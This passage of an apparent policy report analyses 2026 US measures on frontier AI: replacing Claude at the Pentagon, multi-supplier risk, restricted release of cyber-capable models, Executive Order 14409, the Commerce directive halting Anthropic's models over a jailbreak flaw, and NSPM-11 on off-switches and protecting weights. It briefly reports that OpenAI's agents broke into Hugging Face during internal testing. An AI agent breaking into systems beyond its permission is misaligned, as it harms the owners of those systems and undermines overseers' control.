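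### What it costs to replace a model

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the slow removal showed AI models "are not just plug and play". For example, a tool might read intelligence reports and fill in a database with the names, places and dates it finds. To replace the model it uses, engineers have to do four jobs, not just send the reports to a different model.

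The agency has to test the replacement model on reports for which it already knows the right answers, because the earlier results apply only to the old model. Suppose Claude made a serious error in 2 percent of reports and the replacement makes one in 4 percent. The agency would need to run about 1,100 reports through each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A demonstration with 50 reports would probably miss the difference.

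**Rewritten prompts and tools.** Engineers tailor their prompts to one model, often by trial and error. A new model may write dates differently, leave uncertain fields blank or call a search tool in the wrong format, and any of these can break the software that uses its output. If the agency has fine-tuned the old model, it also has to repeat that training on the new one.

Replacing a model means retraining staff. Analysts learn where a model tends to go wrong and check those answers more carefully, but that knowledge can mislead them when the model changes. An analyst who knows that Claude rarely confuses two people with the same name may not notice when its replacement does.

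The agency can't switch off the old model until it trusts the new one, especially during a war. It pays for two sets of computers and licences while engineers compare the two models' answers, and security staff have to protect both systems. Keeping the old model running also gives the agency a fallback if the new one fails.

Contractors face similar work. Many of the products they sell to the government include Claude or were partly built with it. Under the FASCSA designation, the Pentagon can require them to find and report these uses and to stop them in its contracts. According to Mondaq, they have no duty to remove anything until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. It is fairly easy to find a product that sends questions to Claude, but it may be impossible to find every program written with its help. Those programs can keep running after Claude is gone.

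Removing the model also creates a containment problem. Someone has to delete it from each network, along with backups and any fine-tuned versions, and Anthropic doesn't have the access to check that this has been done. The Pentagon has said that it stopped using Claude, but not whether it deleted every copy.

An agency can reduce these costs if, before a dispute, it saves its test reports, keeps model-specific instructions separate from the rest of its software, and sends a small share of routine work to a second model all year. But keeping a second supplier ready means more testing. If a department has 200 such tools and each supplier releases four new model versions a year, it has to run 800 rounds of tests a year for one supplier and 1,600 for two.

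### How many suppliers are enough

The Pentagon left Anthropic on the president's orders; Anthropic never cut it off. A contractual right to keep using a model does little for an agency whose own government has banned that model. NSPM-11's ban on supplier shut-offs covers the opposite case, in which the supplier cuts off the government. A second supplier helps in both cases, and also if the first one's models fall behind, which Michael gave as a reason for having several suppliers.

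More suppliers also give attackers more targets. All eight companies agreed to deploy on both the secret and the top-secret networks. If each sends its own updates to each network, a tampered file could reach the Pentagon through any of 16 channels. Every supplier of a closed model also has its own original weights to protect and employees whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

Some invented figures show how adding suppliers lowers the risk of having no model but raises the risk of a breach. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a year and a 2 percent chance of a serious security breach. Suppose also that they all run in one cloud, which has a 1 percent chance of becoming unavailable. With *n* suppliers, the chance of having no model at some point is about 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ, if unavailable suppliers stay out for the rest of the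 year. The chance of at least one serious breach is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Suppliers | Chance of having no model | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 | 1.2 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 1 percent | 6 percent |
| 8 | 1 percent | 15 percent |

A second supplier removes most of the risk of having no model. Adding more barely reduces that risk, because they all depend on the same cloud, and each one raises the chance of a breach. A breach at one of eight suppliers would probably affect fewer users than a breach at the only one, so the last column overstates the harm. More suppliers may be worth having for lower prices or for skills the first two lack.

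Some of the Pentagon's eight companies depend on others. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide clouds on which other companies' models can run. Nvidia supplies models and has invested in Reflection. It is also the leading maker of AI chips, so a flaw in its chips or a shortage could affect several of the other companies. Google relies less on Nvidia because it designs its own AI chips.

Maven is another shared dependency. Palantir still controls the platform after the change of model, and a dispute with Palantir could cut users off from every model they reach through it. Two models that run on separate clouds and different chips, and that users can reach without Maven, would protect the Pentagon better than eight that depend on the same cloud, chips and platform. The May announcement doesn't specify which cloud will run which model, so outsiders can't tell how close the Pentagon is to that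 arrangement.

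## April to December 2026: restricting the most capable models

While the Pentagon was bringing in more suppliers, AI companies and the White House were deciding who could use the newest models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Software makers could use the model to find and repair flaws, but criminals and spies could use it to break in. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing.

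### A head start for defenders

Selective release gives defenders time to find flaws, write patches and install them before attackers get a similar model. This time only helps if people install the patches. An organisation that updates late may be in more danger than before, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch repaired.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic started with about 50 organisations and raised the number to about 200 on 2 June. With more partners, more software gets repaired, but more people could misuse the model or lose control of an account. If each organisation had a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 40 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200. Anthropic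 can close a compromised account once it notices the problem.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but limited it on 26 June at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it was starting with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". It also cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

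OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities more tightly than the model itself. On 1 September, Astra became the first model the company rated "Critical" for cyber risk under its own safety framework, and OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it began a wider rollout, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra for government review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

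| Model | First users | Wider access | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | About 50 organisations, from April | About 200, from 2 June | Anthropic began before the executive order |
| **Mythos 5**, after a halt in June | "Trusted partners" only | Restrictions ended on 30 June | Agencies designated the partners |
| **GPT-5.6** | A small group, from 26 June | Broad launch cleared by 8 July | Asked for the limit and saw the list of partners |
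| **GPT-6 Astra** | Selected organisations, from 3 September | Paying users soon after, without advanced cyber help | Reviewed the model |

Limiting a model to approved users can't prevent harm that occurs without an outside user. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face in July during internal testing.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made government review mandatory and that a later one gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump called off a planned signing because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes review voluntary and cuts the period to 30 days. It sets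 out four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
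4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when other trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as ending at public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer.

Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These cover most of what a developer would worry about, but Trump didn't set a Security Level or specify where the government should run the model.

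If the NSA runs its classified benchmark on the developer's ordinary servers, the developer could see the test questions. Copying the model to a classified network instead would give thieves another site from which to steal the weights. To reduce both risks, the NSA and the developer could share a secure site at the developer's premises, with cleared staff and separate logs.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This limit applies only to that section, so it doesn't stop an agency from restricting a model under another law. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

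Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly welcomed the order as an important step, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI also wanted mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, which The Decoder notes would favour large companies that can afford it.

### Access for rural hospitals and local utilities

In the same order, Trump told CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". His examples of operators were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. CISA had to start within 30 days, but the agencies setting the threshold for covered models had 60, so CISA might have to start before those models were defined.

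One plan can both restrict a model and spread it, by giving it first to the government, then to trusted partners and later to smaller operators. But the United States has well over a thousand rural hospitals, and a list of 200 organisations can't include most of them. Many of these hospitals also lack the staff to check thousands of possible flaws, and they can't rewrite software they buy.

Most of these hospitals would gain more from patches than from the model. A software company with access can fix a flaw for all its customers without giving each of them a tool for finding more. The order also provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. Patches can't fix everything, because a hospital may have set up its own network badly or depend on equipment whose maker has closed. A contractor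 with access to the model could check such networks for many hospitals.

GOLD EAGLE has a weak legal footing, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records about the effort. Companies that share information about flaws depend on liability protections in a 2015 law. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress had since renewed them only for short periods. A senior official said at the launch that without another renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

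### The directive that halted Anthropic's models

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including that of its own foreign employees. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had been available for three days. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, the government issued the directive because it considered the models emerging technology essential to national security and because it disagreed with Anthropic about a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit.

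According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. It shut off both models for everyone instead of trying to separate foreign users from American ones. This also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, although the dispute was over a flaw in safeguards and Mythos 5 was available only by invitation. The Commerce Department first let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all controls on 30 June.

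The halt lasted eighteen days, from 12 to 30 June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls it a nineteen-day shutdown, which is correct if both dates are included.

The legal basis was unusual. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited a rule on military intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals from any country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

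Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. An engineer who works with a model's weights probably receives the technology, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology was not a release.

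The department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, but the rules exclude compiled software from this kind of export even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the directive's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". On this reasoning, the department had a better case for barring foreign employees from the weights than for barring foreign customers from the service. In May 2025, the department had withdrawn a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for weights.

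A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

The directive showed other governments that they could lose an American model overnight. RUSI expects it to strengthen European efforts to build independent AI, and notes that British defence companies had announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI also warns that the directive may lead countries in the Global South to choose open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

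### A framework the public can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those companies had not yet seen the details ahead of a briefing on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the draft left out details that the final version contained.

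After the briefing, people familiar with the framework said it covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese report based on American news coverage, says developers and officials might disagree about which models qualify, and that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably be subject to review.

The White House has given few reasons for keeping the framework private. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House considers some details of the tests sensitive. A columnist at Semafor partly defends the secrecy because he thinks the review is mainly meant to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would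 want to keep private anyway.

There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score below the threshold, and an adversary could learn which attacks worry the NSA. But publishing the review deadline or the appeal process would reveal little to a rival. De Mooy points out that the government long published the encryption key lengths that triggered export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes five questions that a public framework should answer.

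| De Mooy's question | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| **What makes a model covered?** | The NSA's director applies a classified threshold |
| **How long can a review last?** | Up to 30 days; the order has no rule for extensions or for what happens when the time runs out |
| **Who gets early access?** | Roughly 100 organisations by early August; the selection criteria are secret |
| **Can a developer appeal?** | The order provides no appeal |
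| **What will the public learn?** | Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they took part |

Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities, work for the Pentagon and don't depend on AI companies for money. She also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Both proposals could make the decisions easier to check while keeping the tests secret, though adding assessors would lengthen the process and give another group access to an unreleased model.

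The administration also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy. But in July, CAISI and UK AISI published findings on China's Kimi K3.

### The lawsuit over disclosure

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind the programme, but not the classified benchmark. It sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) gives the group's reasons in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the administration is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress, and that it has already retaliated against an AI company.

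The government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the Office of the National Cyber Director listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all:

- **The framework**, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations.
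- **A draft executive order on AI security** from 24 May, also seven pages, which the government identified as its record of the programme's legal authority. It cited the confidentiality of deliberations and legal advice.
- **Twenty-eight messages to AI laboratories** between 25 June and 17 September, which named partners cleared for early access to a model. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists.

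The national security exemption covers classified information, yet in August the White House said the framework was unclassified. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless the government classified the text later or the official was wrong. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is surprising for a document that officials had discussed with several private companies. A court could check the claim by reading the seven pages privately.

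The messages suggest that laboratories may draw their lists of partners from their customer lists. If so, the first organisations to get a model are probably existing customers. This may quickly reach large software companies and banks, but it is a poor way to find a rural hospital or a local water utility.

In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know whether the framework would let developers share models with foreign governments. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for secrecy.

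### Whether voluntary review has become licensing

Executive Order 14409 does not create a licensing requirement, under which a company would need permission before selling something and face a penalty for selling without it. Just Security adds that Trump could not lawfully have created one without support from an existing statute or a new law, and that courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried.

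Critics reply that developers now behave as if they needed a licence. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the scheme as an involuntary preapproval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it "de facto licensing" and points out that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had shut down Anthropic's models. The center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to write that power into law, with disclosure and court review.

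The GPT-5.6 episode is good evidence that a government request can delay a release. It doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, since the company also supported testing and may have wanted its rivals to accept the same rules. Officials also haven't used an export directive to punish a company for refusing review. The June directive came before the framework existed, and its stated reason was a security flaw.

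Still, the threat is real because the ban on licensing doesn't limit export law. A company that releases a model without review could receive a letter like Anthropic's and lose its customers in an afternoon. It could sue, but Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks, probably faster than a court could have reached a final judgment. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies it was in conflict with. The government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude makes that concern harder to dismiss.

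A fixed deadline would reduce this pressure without ending the review. De Mooy would let the developer release its model at the deadline unless the government invokes a specific law and gives its reasons. Defenders would keep their head start, and a longer restriction could be challenged.

### Whether to exempt open models

At the August briefing, officials told companies that the framework wouldn't cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua adds that the government might later review open models if their abilities improved sharply.

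The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has defended open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Each executive has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that build and run open models, and Anthropic competes with them.

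The exemption changes little for Chinese models. A Chinese developer is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, and a voluntary American scheme can't require it to. The government can test the model once it is public, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but by then attackers can download it too.

The exemption also makes some sense for American developers while open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber abilities. If the government and its partners use the closed model to find flaws first, they have those months to fix them before an open model can find them too. Mythos Preview dates from April, so with an average lag, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. The wait could be longer, because CAISI still found Kimi K3 well behind the American leaders in July.

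A capability threshold would already exclude open models that trail far behind. A separate exemption for open models would matter only for those capable enough to meet the threshold, and those are the ones for which a review would be most useful. Commerce could impose controls on Fable 5 and lift them within weeks, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

Few small developers or universities could train a model that meets the threshold, which weakens the objection supporters can raise that reviews would burden them. Supporters can also argue that attackers need more than a good model. RUSI cites a Chinese state-backed group that used a commercially available model and its own tools to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. This is a reason not to rely on model reviews alone, whether the models are open or closed.

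The government could drop the exemption for American developers and keep the threshold. Most open models would remain free of review, and a developer whose model might qualify could ask the NSA before publishing. Reviewing open models only after a jump in ability wouldn't give defenders the same protection, because if officials first learned of the jump from a published model, they would already have lost the 30 days.

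## June to December 2026: one memorandum orders both

On 5 June 2026, three days after signing Executive Order 14409 on early government access to new models, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It governs how the national security enterprise (the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role) buys, adapts and protects AI. Trump ordered these agencies to adopt the newest models from several suppliers quickly, and to help AI companies protect their best models from theft. The White House published both orders in one short text, with no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

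Most of the instructions came with a deadline of 90 or 120 days.

| Due | Task | What agencies had to have by then |
|---|---|---|
| **3 September** | Sensitive national security issues | A classified annex |
| **3 September** | Computing for the whole enterprise, including high-security sites | A roadmap |
| **3 September** | Rules for AI in national security systems | A policy |
| **3 October** | Faster procurement from several suppliers | Updated processes |
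| **3 October** | Protection against theft and distillation | Partnerships with willing companies |
| **3 October** | Data and model exchanges across enclaves | A start |
| **3 October** | Baseline security practices | A strategy and guidance for White House review |
| **3 October** | Standard testing methods | Methods for White House review |

### Many models for many agencies

Trump wanted the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", and procurement that would close the gap between the models the public can use and those agencies can use. He set no target for the gap. Agencies waited so long for GPT-4 that one could claim progress if it got new models a year after the public.

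Agencies are to start with commercial or open-source models from suppliers "large and small". If security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may customise one or build their own, and should then share the result across the enterprise "where possible". Sharing is not always possible, because secret training data limits who may use a model. The easiest things to share are models adapted with unclassified or invented data, along with the prompts, tools and test questions built around them.

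The wish for diverse suppliers also conflicts with RAND's top level of protection, which calls for very few trusted ones.

### Secure sites and willing companies

The clause on computing combines both aims. It calls for every part of the national security enterprise to have adequate access to advanced computing, and for the roadmap to include a test range for national security uses and new AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". That security wording is vaguer than the AI Action Plan of 2025, which said such data centres must resist attacks by the most capable states. The new facilities depend on money from Congress, so they could be years away even if the roadmap is finished on time.

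The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA were to form partnerships through the NSA's AI Security Center to protect models at the companies that make them. The memorandum suggests that they share intelligence about threats, stage joint attacks to test defences, and do security research that companies can't do alone. They could also help companies vet their staff, which would fill a gap in the draft SL5 standard.

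The partnerships are voluntary, and the public text sets no minimum protection for a company that declines. The baseline practices apply to the national security enterprise, so they don't cover the supplier's original weights.

### Who can switch a model off

The clause on availability affects who holds the weights more than any other. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military or intelligence agencies depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval.

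The grammar leaves some doubt about whether approval excuses a shutdown or only a modification. The White House's *Fact Sheet* settles this informally by applying "prior approval" to all three. The word "capability" is a bigger problem, because a contract can forbid a supplier to switch off a model, and provide a remedy if it does, without removing the supplier's capability to do so. Trump allowed "contractual clauses or other means", which suggests he would accept a promise. Read strictly, though, the clause rules out any model that runs on the supplier's own machines.

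The developer can't control a copy of its model in a government cloud region, but the cloud company, which is also a commercial entity, still can. Only weights on the government's own hardware, or in a region where officials control the off switch, clearly satisfy the strict reading. This has little downside for an open-weight model, but it puts more copies of a closed model outside the supplier's protection, so a clause meant to secure availability makes theft easier.

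It also interferes with attestation. If the supplier checks the agency's hardware and sends a decryption key each time the model restarts, it can disable the model by withholding the key. The NSA or another agency could hold the key instead, with two officials needed to release it, but the supplier would then have to trust the government with both the encrypted file and the key.

The memorandum also doesn't define a material change, which complicates updates. An agency that holds a model's files can detect any change by comparing hashes, but one that uses a hosted model has to infer changes from the model's answers. Requiring approval for every small correction would protect users from surprises but could delay urgent security fixes.

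In the clause, Trump was instructing agencies, although The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes it as a bar on companies withdrawing their models. Companies have to obey it only if a contract or law requires them to, and the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* says that agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. This extends to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. Waivers for sharing threat intelligence are useful for containment, because a company the government no longer buys from may still have a model that foreign spies want.

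Ending a contract can also take the model away from its users. An agency should therefore negotiate the right to keep running its current version after termination, at least until a replacement passes its tests.

### What each aim asks of a network

The clauses leave most engineering decisions to the agencies. The table compares the designs an agency would favour if it pursued each aim alone.

| | Containment | Distribution |
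|---|---|---|
| **Sites** | A few guarded buildings that can withstand state attackers | Computing within reach of every user, at each classification level |
| **Staff** | Few people near the weights, under close vetting | Many trained users, and engineers who can adapt models |
| **Updates** | Signed files, inspected and installed by two people | New versions soon after their public release |
| **Interfaces** | Narrow connections with limits on outgoing data | Common connections to documents, email and other software |
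| **Testing** | Simulated attacks on each site; checks of each copy for tampering | One set of results that every agency accepts |
| **Logging** | A record of every access to the weights, guarded as closely as the model | Shared reports of errors and failures |

Staffing is easier to reconcile with protecting the models than it looks, because analysts don't need access to the weights. The conflict arises with the engineers who adapt the models and with the outside experts Trump wants for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", who need vetting before they can help with sensitive work.

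Interfaces are harder. In May, NSA (2026) published security advice on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. If every agency uses the same standard, an engineer can write one connection to a maintenance database and use it with several suppliers' models, but an attacker can also exploit a flaw in the standard in many places.

Standard tests help both aims. Suppose five suppliers each release four versions a year to ten agencies. If every agency tests every version, the government runs 200 full evaluations. If one team tests each version and the agencies accept its results, that team runs 20, and each agency adds a short check of its own tools and data. The money saved could pay for deeper tests, though a mistake by that team would affect all ten agencies.

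### How an exchange between enclaves could work

Trump gave agencies 120 days to start "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves", for tasks that several agencies share. No public document describes the design, so what follows is inference from how classified networks already work.

The simplest exchange would be a catalogue with controlled copying. For an open-weight model, it might work like this:

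1. An agency submits the model on an unclassified network, with its licence, its hash, its origin and the agency's test results.
2. A central team repeats the most important tests and signs the file and its record.
3. A cross domain solution carries the signed package up to the secret and top-secret networks.
4. Each enclave checks the signature, runs a short test on its own machines and reports that it holds a copy.
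5. If someone later finds a backdoor, the team sends every enclave a signed notice to stop using that version.

The inventory in the fourth step makes a recall possible. It would also show a spy where the models are, so the exchange would have to protect it.

Agencies could share adapted models through the same catalogue, but a model trained on secret records could move only to more secret networks, and its users would still need permission for any restricted programme in the training data. For an agency on a less secret network, a reviewer could remove anything sensitive from a description of the training method, and the agency could then repeat the training on its own records.

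Shared data needs a separate permission for training models. An analyst may be allowed to read a report but not to train a model on it, because the model could reveal the report's contents to people who aren't allowed to read it. A catalogue should therefore record both permissions and who can withdraw them.

For closed models, an exchange could share access instead of files. One site would run the model, and agencies at the same classification level would send it questions. This works badly between levels because a top-secret question can't go to a secret site, and an answer from a top-secret site needs review before it goes to a secret network. The practical minimum is therefore about one copy per classification level rather than one per agency, with extra copies for programmes too restricted to share a machine.

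A shared site would also have to keep the agencies using it separate. Agencies could require their own logs, document stores and encryption keys, and require that no information pass from one agency's session into another's. A long outage would affect all of them, so each level might need a reserve site, which would add another copy of the model.

### Copies, suppliers and shared causes

The chance of theft rises with the number of enclaves that hold a copy of a closed model's weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each enclave has a 1 percent chance per year of having the weights stolen, and that the risks are independent. With *n* enclaves, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 9.6 percent for ten. To bring the total back to 1 percent, each of the ten would need a risk of about 0.1 percent. Three shared copies, one for each of three levels, would give a total of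 about 3 percent.

The supplier's own sites limit how much the government can reduce the total risk by holding fewer copies. If those sites add an independent 2 percent risk, the total is 11.4 percent with ten government copies, 4.9 percent with three, and still 2 percent with none.

Having more suppliers reduces the risk of losing all of them. If each of three suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a year, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

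Neither set of risks is likely to be independent. Ten enclaves may run the same access control software, and three suppliers may use the same chips. Let *c* be the yearly chance of an event that affects them all, and *q* the chance of a separate failure at each. Then:

*chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ*

*chance of losing every supplier = c + (1 − c)qⁿ*

In the table, each enclave's total risk stays at 1 percent, but a shared software flaw accounts for half of it. Each supplier's total risk stays at 5 percent, and a shared event accounts for 1 percentage point of that.

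| Outcome in one year | Independent risks | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the model from at least one of ten enclaves | 9.6 percent | 5.4 percent |
| A thief gets into all ten enclaves | Practically zero | 0.5 percent |
| All three suppliers become unavailable | 0.01 percent | 1 percent |

The shared cause lowers the chance of any theft, because a thief needs only one weak enclave and ten identical enclaves offer fewer separate chances of finding one than ten different enclaves do. The agency can manage with one working supplier, but the shared cause makes it about 80 times as likely that every supplier fails, because similar suppliers tend to fail together.

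Shared software still carries risk. If the flaw came on top of the original 1 percent instead of replacing part of it, the chance of a theft would rise to about 10 percent. The harm also depends on what the enclaves hold. Losing ten copies of one commercial model is little worse than losing one, but a flaw that opens all ten enclaves is a disaster if each holds a model trained on different secrets. A government could reasonably use its best-tested design everywhere for the commercial model and vary the defences around the models trained on secrets.

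### Sorting models by sensitivity

An agency doesn't have to choose one number of copies for every model. The memorandum mentions "cutting-edge" technologies, "most critical" systems and "high-security" systems, but the public text defines none of these terms. The classified annex may. A workable set of tiers could look like this:

| Model | Main danger | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Public open-weight model** | Tampering | Copy freely after checks |
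| **Released closed model** | Theft from the supplier or an agency | One or two guarded copies per classification level |
| **Model adapted with secret records** | Leaks of the records | Only enclaves cleared for all of the training data |
| **Unreleased model with dangerous abilities** | Theft by a state | One or very few sites, with narrow remote access |

Each party that might assign the tiers has a reason to get them wrong. A supplier knows its model best but may rate it too low in order to win more customers. An agency that wants the model may also rate it too low in order to get access. The NSA knows the threats and already decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers, but it may rate models too high because security officials rarely suffer when staff have to wait for a tool.

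Two separate ratings would reduce this problem. The NSA and the supplier could rate how valuable the original weights would be to a thief, while the agency that owns the training records rates what the model may have learned from them. The stricter rating would apply. The rating of the original weights should expire, perhaps every six months, because open models have been catching up with closed ones in roughly that time. The agency's rating should last as long as the records stay secret.

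Tiers may invite overclassification, and nobody knows all of a model's abilities when it arrives. An agency may discover months later that better tools make a moderately capable model dangerous. It can then raise the model's tier, but this achieves little unless the agency can find and remove the copies.

### Reactions to the memorandum

Two former officials assessed NSPM-11 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the government depends on technology it can't build itself, so it uses contracts, security help and competition between suppliers to gain leverage. He thinks the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, not as a trade-off.

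An agency that copies a closed model to a tenth enclave trades some protection for access, even if it promises both, though Nguyen's account fairly describes the administration's intention. His account works better for testing, where the same effort can help agencies adopt a model faster and find out whether it is safe. He also points out that the ban on shutdowns settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides which uses are lawful. He wants Congress to decide that and to write the main safeguards into law.

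Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum continues Biden's NSM-25 more than it changes it. He has a good case on theft, since both presidents offered AI companies help and let them choose their own level of protection. He doubts that people will trust this administration to follow its own rules on accountability, and asks what the country gains by giving up the talent and technology of a company like Anthropic.

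The White House blames NSM-25 for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The timing only partly supports this, because the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov and awarded Anthropic its large contract under Trump.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco is more favourable and welcomes the updated policies and the plans to bring in technical talent.

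The civil liberties group EPIC is the harshest of these critics. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that NSM-25 came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 came with no replacement. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11's privacy language refers to American citizens, although constitutional protections cover many noncitizens too. The administration can reply that it ordered a governance policy within 90 days. That would answer EPIC only if the policy contains specific limits, since the memorandum itself mostly requires agencies to obey existing law.

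### What appeared by the October deadline

Much of the work due by 3 September and 3 October could have happened out of public view. The annex is classified, and agencies had to send the baseline practices and testing methods to the White House before publishing them. Agencies only had to "initiate" the exchanges, and a meeting or a small trial might be enough to meet that requirement.

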